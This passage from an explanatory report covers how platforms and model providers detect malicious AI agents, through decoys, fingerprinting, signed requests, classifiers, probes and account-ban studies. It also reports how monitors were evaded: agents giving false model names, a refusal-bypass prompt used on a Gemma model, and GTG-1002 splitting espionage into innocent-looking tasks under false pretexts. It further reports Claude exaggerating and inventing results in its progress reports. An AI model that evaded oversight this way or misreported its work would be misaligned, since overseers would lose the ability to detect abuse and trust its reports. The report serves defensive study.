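Decoys instead bring the false-positive rate close to zero. Suppose a fifth of the malicious sessions on the imaginary platform open a planted file, and only one harmless session in 10 million does. The decoy would produce 20 correct alarms and one false alarm a day. It would miss most of the malicious sessions, but nearly every alarm would be worth investigating.

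Honest agents could make decoys unreliable, because an assistant told to tidy a whole drive will open the decoy file along with everything else. If one harmless session in 100,000 did so, there would be about 100 false alarms to 20 correct ones. Hostile agents may also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an attacking agent correctly identified common honeypots 97 per cent of the time when its instructions described the telltale signs, and 19 per cent of the time when they did not. An operator who only sends fraudulent messages from an ordinary account may never encounter a decoy.

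The argument also depends on someone having to investigate each alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies. A platform could also ask the account holder to confirm an action, or delay a large transfer.

In the worked example, such a check would interrupt one harmless session in 1,000. If 99 per cent of those harmless sessions passed and 90 per cent of the malicious ones failed, about 100 harmless and 86 malicious sessions would reach an analyst, so nearly half of the analyst's cases would be malicious.

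Those pass rates are plausible for a stolen token, since the thief may be unable to answer for the owner, but not when the operator owns the account and can press "confirm". The owner of a hijacked assistant might also approve the transfer, thinking it was part of the job.

Mistaken responses can also do damage. *BlueSTAR* (2026) tested a language model that defended a network by working directly from its raw records. Of the model's 469 actions, 313 were attempts to cut the defender's own machine off from the network. A much more expensive model also chose the wrong machine in all 20 samples. When the system first organised the records by the account or machine responsible, the model took four actions, all against the right targets, and contained the attack.

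### How agents differ from human intruders

Malicious agents on permitted services have a lot in common with intruders who "live off the land" by using legitimate tools already on a system. In both cases the defender has to know what is normal for an account, because using the tools is not evidence of misuse. But the comparison fails in several ways.

| | Human intruder using the system's own tools | Malicious agent using a permitted service |
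|---|---|---|
| Tools | Programs already on the network | Functions open to ordinary customers |
| Malicious files to recognise | Few or none | Few or none |
| Honest users of the same tools | Mostly administrators with regular habits | People and agents whose tasks vary widely |
| Trying a new method | Takes skill and time | Costs little |
| Pace | Often slow, with long pauses | As fast as the service allows, unless the operator slows it down |
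| Record of intentions | Usually none | Possibly the instructions in a provider's log |

Agents can easily vary their code and commands. Compare the Cloud's *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* (2026) reports that one attacker used 12 agents to write and test 80 modules for exploiting vulnerabilities and 70 evasion techniques within days. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) found that an agent running on a small language model produced different commands from one run to the next, which makes it hard to write a signature for them. This inconsistency also exposed the agent, since it repeated itself and got stuck in dead ends.

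Malicious agents may follow similar overall plans. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) recorded 2,400 hostile agent sessions on a decoy industrial controller. Every agent read from the controller before changing anything, and about nine in ten of the values they wrote were the same number, the largest that would fit. One test team ran all the agents, so its set-up may explain some of the uniformity.

*Beyond Automation* (2026) also found that a model in the same configuration tended to repeat the same method of attack until a person redirected it. A detector that looks for the order of the steps may therefore catch attacks that a search for exact commands would miss, at least until someone redirects the model.

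An agent's speed leaves defenders less time to respond. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* says that the agent gained administrator privileges within 13 hours. An agent can also try hundreds of approaches where a person might try five. Kaspersky notes that these attempts can alert a defender but can also hide the few actions that matter. To avoid attention, an operator can tell the agent to wait between steps, as Volt Typhoon's human operators waited between theirs.

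The change in honest behaviour may be the hardest to deal with. Baselines depend on fairly stable habits, but an assistant might sort photographs in the morning and install software in the afternoon, so an analyst can infer much less from a departure from its usual activity.

Agents can also imitate other attackers' methods. Balassone and colleagues gave their agents the profiles of five known hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. In the ten successful attacks, 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques matched the assigned group's profile. The researchers argue that investigators could mistake such an agent for the real group. The figures don't quite establish that, because many groups share techniques and one attack could match several profiles. But they are another reason not to identify an intruder by methods alone.

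The defender's one real advantage is the record of the agent's instructions, since a human intruder may never write down why they opened a mailbox. If the operator wrote the instructions honestly and the model provider still has them, they can show that an apparently ordinary search was the start of a theft.

### When the model belongs to the victim

*Living Off the LLM*, by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, considers an intruder who uses a language model already installed on the victim's computer. No outside provider would have a log of the requests, and no traffic to a provider would appear on the network, so only the victim could have a record.

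The researchers built a basic demonstration, a script that searched the computer for a model and prompted it to write the missing parts of a program. The finished program could secretly delete files from a training dataset and start again whenever the computer restarted. The harmful code was not in the original script, and the model could write it differently each time, so antivirus software had no fixed code to recognise.

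The model, a small one from Google's open-weight Gemma family, refused an openly malicious request but helped more readily with small, low-level tasks. Platforms have the same problem when they judge actions individually. The researchers also used a prompt designed to get around refusals. They suggest that companies treat a model's refusals as a security feature and models without such limits as a risk.

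The demonstration shows that the method can work, but not how well it avoids detection, because the researchers report no test against security software. The intruder also has to bring the script, so this is not a pure case of living off the land. The researchers' proposed defences include logging every prompt and response with the user's identity and the time, filtering both for signs of abuse, and turning off code generation for people who don't need it. The logging would give a company the kind of record that model providers have for hosted models.

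### Telling agents from human intruders

Studies from 2026 show that defenders can learn a lot about an agent, but the studies offer little direct evidence on whether an agent's intrusion looks different from a person's. Pasquini and colleagues came closest to a practical test, using decoy services that appear to hold valuable credentials. To get the credentials, a visitor must name the model it runs on and write short texts, such as a log entry for a planned change. The defender accepts the name if it looks genuine. Otherwise, software compares the writing with samples from known models.

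On two of these decoys, the method picked the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 per cent of runs, mostly because the agents gave their names. The writing alone identified the model in about half of the runs. In a smaller test with six models, Pasquini and colleagues told the agents to give a false name. The accuracy of identification by name then fell from 95 to 8 per cent, while the accuracy of the writing comparison fell only from 81 to 77 per cent.

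These results show that agents have recognisable styles. However, every visitor was an agent, so the study did not measure how often the method would mistake a person for a model. A person who asked a model to write the log entry might well match that model's style.

To separate agents from people, the 2024 honeypot used hidden instructions to find visitors that responded like a language model, and response times to rule out humans, who can't answer as quickly. Response times can't rule out ordinary scripts, which are also fast. *22 Seconds to Compromise* (Jiminez, 2026) describes a scripted attack that logged in to a decoy server, installed a way back in and changed the main password within 22 seconds.

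Hidden instructions have become less useful too. Pasquini and colleagues tried some on five models. All the agents recognised the trick during the attack, and none revealed its true name.

*Beyond Automation* compares people and agents on the same target. Two people working without a language model reached the internal network through a gateway, while an autonomous agent kept exploring a website. The agent found 22 genuine weaknesses there but none on the internal network. This suggests a difference in approach, but two people are too few to establish a human pattern, and the comparison doesn't test whether a defender could tell people and agents apart. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) leaves to future work how visible its attacking agents would be in standard security logs.

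The evidence from websites is better. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) distinguished seven browsing agents from people by their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. But *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) traces the detectable signal to browser automation rather than to the agent's reasoning. An agent that uses a mail service's API produces no mouse movements to detect.

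In real incidents, investigators often can't tell whether AI was involved. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that AI use is often invisible in security data. In one case, Sophos could prove AI was used only because the attacker had left the software on a device that investigators could examine.

A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) thought it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended monitoring agents the same way as human intruders. Even a test that perfectly distinguished agents from people would not change the worked example, because all 10 million of its sessions are agent sessions.

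## What platforms can tell about an automated visitor

A website's operator may want to know whether a visitor is automated, which agent it is, and whether it is doing harm. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An online shop may know that software is filling a basket but not whose software it is. It may know that the agent is OpenAI's but not whether the customer using it is paying with a stolen card. It may also recognise an attack without knowing which program is carrying it out.

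Cequence, a company that sells bot defences, reported two cases in autumn 2026 in which automated visitors misrepresented what they were (Pogorelec, 2026, *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*). In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. The visitors were bots trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, an attack called credential stuffing. The attack produced about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

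The other case involved a large telecom carrier. In September, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic began signing in on the carrier's sites, passing multi-factor authentication, reviewing bills and adding devices to carts. It presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. When a new version of that browser came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the new version's share of the automated traffic rose from almost zero to about 98 per cent in 48 hours, as it would if one operator were updating a fleet of browsers in the cloud. Cequence's system scored more than 270,000 of the stream's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

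### Names and network addresses

A web request normally includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or program making the request. The sender can write anything in it. The string is most useful for identifying crawlers, which collect pages in bulk and whose owners often want websites to recognise them. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each give separate names to the bots that gather training data, index pages for search and fetch pages to answer a user's question. A site can use these names to block one bot and admit another. It can also set rules for crawlers in robots.txt, a file they are supposed to obey but may ignore. These measures don't cover an agent that uses a regular browser and never gives a bot's name.

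Attackers also pose as AI crawlers, presumably because many sites let well-known crawlers through. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts more than 6 million requests from attackers who did this while scanning for credentials and other private files. Fastly sells a firewall that blocks such impostors. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor who posed as 32 AI bots to look for credentials.

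A platform can sometimes check the name a bot gives against the network address its request comes from. Some AI companies publish the addresses their bots use, so a request that names one of those bots but comes from another address is probably fake. The check doesn't work for agents that run on the user's own computer, such as Perplexity's Comet browser or Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, because their requests come from the same home or office connection as the user's own browsing.

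Agents that run in the cloud are easier to notice. Meta's Muse, a personal agent launched in September 2026, uses a browser on a cloud machine. DataDome, another seller of bot defences, found that 99.3 per cent of Muse requests in a sample came from cloud and content-delivery networks. A shop could reasonably infer that such a visitor is automated, but not that it is Muse, because anyone can rent a cloud server. An operator can also make traffic appear to come from a household by relaying it through home routers, as Volt Typhoon did.

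Large traffic figures should be treated with care because most of them count crawlers. DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from what it calls AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5 per cent on the previous quarter, but two Meta crawlers made almost half of them. Browsers driven by agents, including Muse, made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August but still less than 1 per cent of DataDome's average monthly total for the quarter. *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a claim by Akamai, which like DataDome sells bot defences, that AI helped drive a 300 per cent rise in bot traffic in 2025.

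In a Cequence sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85 per cent consisted of reading pages or comparing products. About one visit in seven went on to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account, where an impostor could do real damage. DataDome found that 8.9 per cent of the Muse requests it sampled reached sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms.

### Fingerprints of browsers and connections

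A script on a web page can read the visitor's screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and many other settings, which together form a browser fingerprint. The connection has a fingerprint too, because a browser sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. A visitor that identifies itself as Chrome but opens its connection the way a simple script does is probably not Chrome.

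Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested such clues in *Whose Agent Are You?* by sending six agents, three traditional crawlers and some human volunteers to a website they had built. Two of the agents sent inconsistent information: AutoGen gave conflicting browser names, and Browser Use broke the rules for the headers that describe how a request came about. But the agents from Anthropic and Google looked almost identical on these clues, and the researchers needed other signals to separate them.

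Browser fingerprints had a similar weakness in the study by Wang and colleagues. Their classifier reached an F1 score of only about 0.8 when it used fingerprints alone. Some agents had distinctive fingerprints, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. But OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all produced the same fingerprint on the same Mac, because the fingerprint mostly described the Mac.

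Even 0.8 may be too high, because the human volunteers used their own computers, so no person in the study shared a fingerprint with an agent. In ordinary use, a person and the agent in that person's browser will often share one. Fingerprints can also be false. Skyvern, an open-source agent, reported a New York time zone and a large screen regardless of the machine it ran on.

### Timing and behaviour

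Agents are less likely to pass for people by accident in how they use a page. Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Three of the agents pasted text into boxes. Those that typed did so faster than any person could, with average gaps between keys of about 1.4 milliseconds for Manus, 5.3 for Browser Use and 9.5 for Skyvern. People typed far more slowly and much less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. The agents also scrolled in sudden jumps. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was on a Mac but pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

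Kang and colleagues designed pages to reveal such differences. One had a button that appeared only when the cursor was over a panel, to test whether an agent would find it with the mouse or read it from the page's code. Another was a quiz in which the hidden labels of the answer buttons did not match the visible text. A third waited 1.5 to 3 seconds before confirming a click, which separated agents that wait for a response from agents that continue without one.

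Wang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score above 0.999 using behaviour alone. Kang and colleagues combined timing, connection details, headers and behaviour, and identified every agent type correctly. Their F1 score was already above 0.6 after three requests, mainly because of the network signals, since a visitor has done little by that point.

These scores show that agents in their ordinary settings differ from people and from one another, but not how well a detector would work against an operator trying to evade it. Both teams tested their detectors on the same agents they had trained them on, using their own websites and set tasks. Claude normally filled in text boxes without typing, but switched to keystrokes when the prompt asked for them. Skyvern's typing delay is set in code that anyone can edit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future agents may behave more like people.

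They also compared their classifier with the bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare caught one of the seven agents, while their classifier caught all seven. The comparison favours their classifier because it was trained on recordings of the same agents, and a commercial service has to be much more careful about blocking customers. Still, the result suggests that in early 2026 most agents could get past a widely used defence without trying to.

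Timing can also expose a group of visitors even when each one looks normal. The speed of the browser update revealed the cloud fleet at the telecom carrier, though no single session did. DataDome also saw that Muse's traffic rose and fell during the day as people's activity does, unlike traffic from a scheduled crawl. Such patterns take days or weeks to emerge, so they are of little use in stopping a particular purchase.

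### From automation to harm

A score for how automated a visitor looks is a poor guide to whether it is doing harm. Arkose Labs, another company that sells bot defences, found that 96.8 per cent of sessions from an agent called Instinct looked medium or high risk, because Instinct uses techniques that attackers also use. Yet Arkose linked none of Instinct's sessions to an attack, Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*. Harmful traffic can also score low. At one global consumer brand, Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and about 82 per cent of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection.

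Cequence advises platforms to judge a session by what it does. A visitor that only tries the sign-in page and fails every time is abusive, whatever it claims to be. It also helps to know which pages attract the most attacks. Arkose identified 70.5 per cent of sessions on registration pages as attempts to open fake accounts, so false alarms are much less of a problem there.

But credential stuffing is easy to detect, because honest customers do not produce 400,000 failed logins. The thief in the invented mailbox case logs in once with a valid token, so there would be no failed logins to notice. Arkose's finding about Instinct has the same limit. Arkose found no attack, but a quiet theft through a valid account might not have looked like one.

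All these companies profit when customers believe that older defences no longer work. Their request counts are probably sound, but their "legitimate" and "malicious" labels come from their own products, and no outside party has checked those labels against what the visitors were doing.

### How signed requests work

A cryptographic signature makes a name much harder to borrow. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a general method called HTTP Message Signatures in 2024. Web Bot Auth is a proposal for applying it to bots and agents. In outline, it works like this:

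1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed place on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software assembles a short text. The text contains the domain of the site it is visiting, the address where the company publishes its keys, the times when the signature begins and expires, an identifier for the key, and a tag for Web Bot Auth. It may also contain a random number for one-time use.
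3. The software signs this text with the private key. It adds three headers to the request, which give the location of the public key, the list of what the signature covers, and the signature itself.
4. The platform gets the public key, rebuilds the text from the request it received, and checks that the signature matches. Only someone with the private key could have produced a match.
5. The platform checks that the signature has not expired. If there is a one-time number, it can reject a number it has seen before, which stops an eavesdropper from copying a signed request and sending it again.
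6. The platform decides what it will let this company's agents do.

The credential stuffers at the marketplace would have failed at step 4. They could type the agent's name but could not sign for it.

The scheme suits agents in the cloud, where the company controls the machine that sends the request. It is harder to use for an agent on a customer's laptop. If the company put its private key in software that anyone can download, somebody would soon extract it, so the company has to sign on its own servers or issue a separate key to each installation. Open-source agents such as Browser Use may have no company behind them, only thousands of operators who could each publish their own key.

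A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the request. It does not prove that the holder is honest, because an attacker can register a new domain and publish a key there. It also does not identify the customer. If a million people use the same agent, all their requests may have the same company's signature, and linking a request to a person requires other records. The signature must cover the site's domain but not necessarily the contents of a form, so it cannot be relied on to prove what the agent did. Nor does it show whether an assistant has been hijacked, because a hijacked assistant signs its requests the same way as before.

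Akamai's data illustrate how little a platform learns about a visitor's purpose by confirming its identity. *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking* (Zorz, 2026) reports that verified AI crawlers have moved from fetching pages to sending many POST requests, which websites use for logins, carts and checkouts. Online shops received 44.8 per cent of these requests in a 30-day sample. Akamai did not say what the crawlers were doing when asked. A shop that has verified a crawler still has to check its own logs to see what the crawler did there.

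### How many agents identify themselves

Web Bot Auth was still unfinished in autumn 2026. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for letting websites set conditions and prices for agents, cites a September IETF draft of the protocol and a separate June draft for a registry of signing agents. Wang and colleagues note that some bot-detection companies had already begun to implement the protocol.

Arkose's figures for July to September 2026 suggest that few agents were using signatures. Arkose found no verified disclosure of identity in 97.7 per cent of the agent sessions it considered legitimate, so at most 2.3 per cent had a signature, and perhaps fewer, since a company could verify an agent by other means. The figure covers only Arkose's customers, in banking, gaming, technology and travel. It also depends on which agents are popular. Muse, whose sessions rose more than thirtyfold in September,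 appears on networks as Chrome.

Wider adoption of signing would make alarms more reliable if malicious sessions stayed unsigned. Suppose the imaginary platform with 10 million agent sessions a day runs its detector only on unsigned sessions, and none of the 100 malicious ones is signed. If 2.3 per cent of honest sessions are signed, the share of correct alarms barely changes from 0.94 per cent. If 90 per cent are signed, false alarms fall from about 10,000 to 1,000 and almost 9 per cent of alarms are correct. But malicious sessions can also be signed if they come from a hijacked assistant or from a thief who subscribes to a well-known agent.

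### Reasons to hide and reasons to borrow a name

If every honest agent identified itself, platforms could give the rest more attention. Wang and colleagues object that identification is voluntary, so malicious operators can decline to take part, and even well-meaning ones may not identify their agents consistently. Signatures can stop an impostor from passing as a well-known agent, but the impostor can still pose as a person using Chrome. Posing as a person becomes suspicious only once honest agents have stopped doing it.

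Honest agents have a practical reason not to identify themselves as AI, because websites block visitors that do. In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that over the following six months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. Publishers objected that AI crawlers took many pages and sent back few readers. In mid-2025 Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every reader it sent back, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's fetched 73,000.

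These figures concern crawlers. A shop has less reason to block an agent that has a customer's credit card, unless the shop would rather have customers browse the site themselves. Earlier research cited by Kang and colleagues found active blocking on only 2 per cent of the 10,000 most popular websites.

There is little sign so far that sites admit agents but show them something worse, such as higher prices or misleading text. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) measured what websites serve to automated readers and found that content written only for agents is rare. Whether an agent can reach a site at all depends on how the intermediaries between them enforce their rules. For now, an agent that identifies itself honestly seems much more likely to be blocked than deceived.

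### Amazon and Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is a hard case because the customer wanted the agent on the site and Amazon did not. Perplexity is an AI company whose browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer. An optional assistant in Comet can shop for the user. It sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon sees a customer's account opened from a customer's computer.

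Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the two companies mainly disagreed about how Comet should identify itself. Perplexity chose a user-agent string that does not show whether the customer has switched on the assistant. A string that did show this would have let Amazon block the assistant. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier anyway on 19 August 2025, and alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. The parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered its user-agent string after the block.

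Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge said it was a close call but granted a preliminary injunction against Comet. Perplexity appealed, arguing that if the ruling stood, platforms could use criminal law to keep out rival tools their own customers had chosen, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). The argument has some force because Amazon has sold its own agent products since 2025.

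On 4 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity should be responsible for it. Judge Smith, writing for the court, held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity did not access them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using the assistant.

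Smith kept the ruling narrow. It does not decide what would follow if Perplexity turned out to have more control over the assistant, whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, or whether agents should identify themselves. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon has a security reason to want shopping agents to identify themselves, because an unannounced agent signs in with a customer's credentials and behaves unlike the customer, as an account thief does. But the court found Amazon's evidence of security risk limited, and some of Amazon's complaints are commercial, such as its objection that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. Perplexity also had good reason to expect that Amazon would block Comet if it identified itself, because Amazon had already said Comet was not welcome. A rule that agents must identify themselves would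 probably work better if it also limited the grounds on which a platform could turn them away.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Comet on 10 September. Amazon then turned from hacking law to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove this, it may matter a good deal, because the ruling rested on the facts then before the court.

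Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. In a popup, Amazon told customers who sent Muse to its store that an unauthorised AI agent was violating its conditions of use. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment details, which are kept in secure storage. Amazon evidently recognised Muse even though it did not identify itself, and Muse's cloud addresses may have made it easier to recognise than Comet, which runs on the customer's laptop.

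## What model providers can tell from their own logs

A model provider's logs contain the instructions a customer gave their agent, which a shop doesn't know even when it recognises the agent. Most of what the public knows about how providers use these logs comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish reports on accounts they have banned. Both companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the logs.

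### From a flagged request to a ban

The first check is usually a classifier, a program that scores text for signs of a particular kind of abuse. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes classifiers that examine users' requests and Claude's responses, either before a response is sent or afterwards. Checking beforehand can prevent harm, while checking afterwards can take more of the conversation into account. Both depend on the text looking suspicious, as a request to write ransomware does. The thief in the invented mailbox case only asks an assistant to move "my invoices" to "my drive", which looks like an ordinary request.

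A probe is a small classifier that examines a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train it to recognise the activations that accompany, say, malware development. Probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, and they may catch a request whose odd wording gets past a text classifier. But a probe can only detect information present in the activations, so it can't tell someone who has stolen access to a mailbox from its owner if nothing in the conversation distinguishes them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic has extended its probes to behaviour typical of its highest-risk accounts, but gives no error rates.

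Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic's investigators use Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations and describes each group. They also use hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. With these, an analyst might notice 300 accounts sending versions of the same request. But a summary can leave out the one odd tool call in a long session. The person running the accounts may also have the model's answers long before anyone reads the summary.

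Partners sometimes notice an operation before the model provider does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account that produced pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic. Anthropic found the account after a tip from INPACT and its All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates Russian influence. A tip from OpenAI about a banned operator who had returned to its service led Anthropic to a Kenyan campaign that wrote political posts in batches of 50. Tips can expose an operation whose requests look harmless, but they depend on someone else noticing it first.

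Human investigators then read the material, look for connected accounts and decide what to ban. They can weigh context that a classifier misses, but they see only the cases that software or a partner brings to them. They identify the person behind an account only "where the evidence allows", according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page.

*System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. In the same period, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans. The error rate could be much higher or lower than those figures suggest, because most banned users never appealed. The total also covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so it is a poor guide to how many accounts ran harmful agents.

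### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from the larger set of accounts banned for that reason because the records were detailed enough to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK sorts methods into tactics, such as reconnaissance, and more specific techniques within each tactic.

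For each account, the researchers summarized what the user had done and matched the actions in the summary to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Malware development was the most common activity, found in 560 accounts. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

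Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the operator's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Risk formulas often multiply such factors, but this one adds them so that an account with working malware and no known victim does not score zero. The score ranks cases by how worrying they are and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

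The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which weights lateral movement and a few other activities most heavily.

Technical skill was only weakly correlated with risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, to avoid comparing it with itself, and found that differences in skill accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28). The number of techniques an account used had a similarly weak correlation with risk (*r* = 0.27).

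About 80 per cent of the banned accounts had used Claude Code. Their risk scores were no different from those of accounts that used the chat interface or the API. The share of all Claude Code users who are malicious could still be tiny.

### The accounts nobody caught

A provider can't calculate its detection rate from the accounts it catches, because it doesn't know how many it misses. A provider that had caught 832 malicious accounts in total would have a detection rate of 83 per cent if there were 1,000 such accounts, and 1 per cent if there were 83,200.

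The mix of accounts can mislead too. Here is an invented example in which the number of malicious accounts never changes and the provider simply gets better at catching the more dangerous ones:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk accounts that exist | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of them caught | 20% | 20% |
| Higher-risk accounts that exist | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of them caught | 10% | 25% |
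| Higher-risk share of all caught accounts | 33% | 56% |

The last row shows the same rise as the study, even though attackers' behaviour stays the same. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise they found. They also note that operators' methods shifted towards work inside a victim's network. For example, searches for user accounts rose by 8.9 per cent, while capability development fell by 12 per cent. This is some evidence of a real change, though better detection of live intrusions would shift the figures in the same direction.

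Choosing accounts with detailed records adds another bias. An operator who spreads an attack over several accounts leaves less of a record in each, so the study probably underrepresents cautious operators.

To estimate how many malicious accounts it misses, a provider needs a second source of cases that doesn't depend on its own detectors. It could in principle review random sessions, but if 1 in 100,000 is malicious, reviewers would have to read a million sessions to find about ten. Tips from partners take less work. If partners independently report 50 malicious accounts and the provider had already flagged 30 of them, a reasonable first guess is that it catches 60 per cent. That guess would be too high if partners tend to notice the same careless operators that the provider does.

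### An espionage campaign made of ordinary requests

In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains how the group hid its purpose. After a human operator entered a target, the group's software divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

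This worked long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

The overall pattern was much more revealing than any single request. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggested that Claude was sorting through stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. Agents worked on several targets at once and resumed where they had left off days earlier. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people approved decisions such as which data to take.

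None of these signs is conclusive alone. Coding agents doing legitimate work also send requests quickly, and real security firms scan networks with permission. The combination is harder to explain as security testing, especially when the targets include government agencies in several countries.

Guru and colleagues later gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts, so a detector that counted techniques would not have singled it out. The researchers attribute the high score to how the group linked the techniques into a mostly autonomous operation. However, they scored the case after a full investigation, when they already knew about the state backing and the victims. A detector working from live traffic would have had less information.

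The case also shows that a provider's log can be wrong about what happened. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, but someone who read only Claude's progress reports would have overestimated the damage.

### Stolen keys and the wrong customer

Programs that call a hosted model send an API key, a secret string the provider uses to identify which account to bill. Anyone who steals the key can run an agent under that account.

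Anthropic's September report describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole AI keys from organisations they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack others, breaking into a French retail chain and probing an online identity service. The provider's log recorded all of this activity under the account of the company whose key they had stolen.

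In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched published software packages for exposed keys, checked which ones worked, and rotated requests among them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' traffic. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the hacktivist got into at least 14 of its 42 targets.

The provider is better placed than a mail service to notice that an API key has been stolen. For example, it might see a key that is normally used to answer customers' questions about shoes being used to write code for breaking into websites. The change in use is much smaller if the victim is a software company whose developers use Claude all day, and an attacker who rotates between stolen keys leaves less of the attack in each key's logs.

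The right response depends on who the provider thinks is responsible. If someone stole the account's API key, banning the account punishes the victim and does little to stop a thief who has more keys. Cancelling the key and warning its owner is better, and the owner may then be able to find out how the thief got the key.

### Putting a name to an operator

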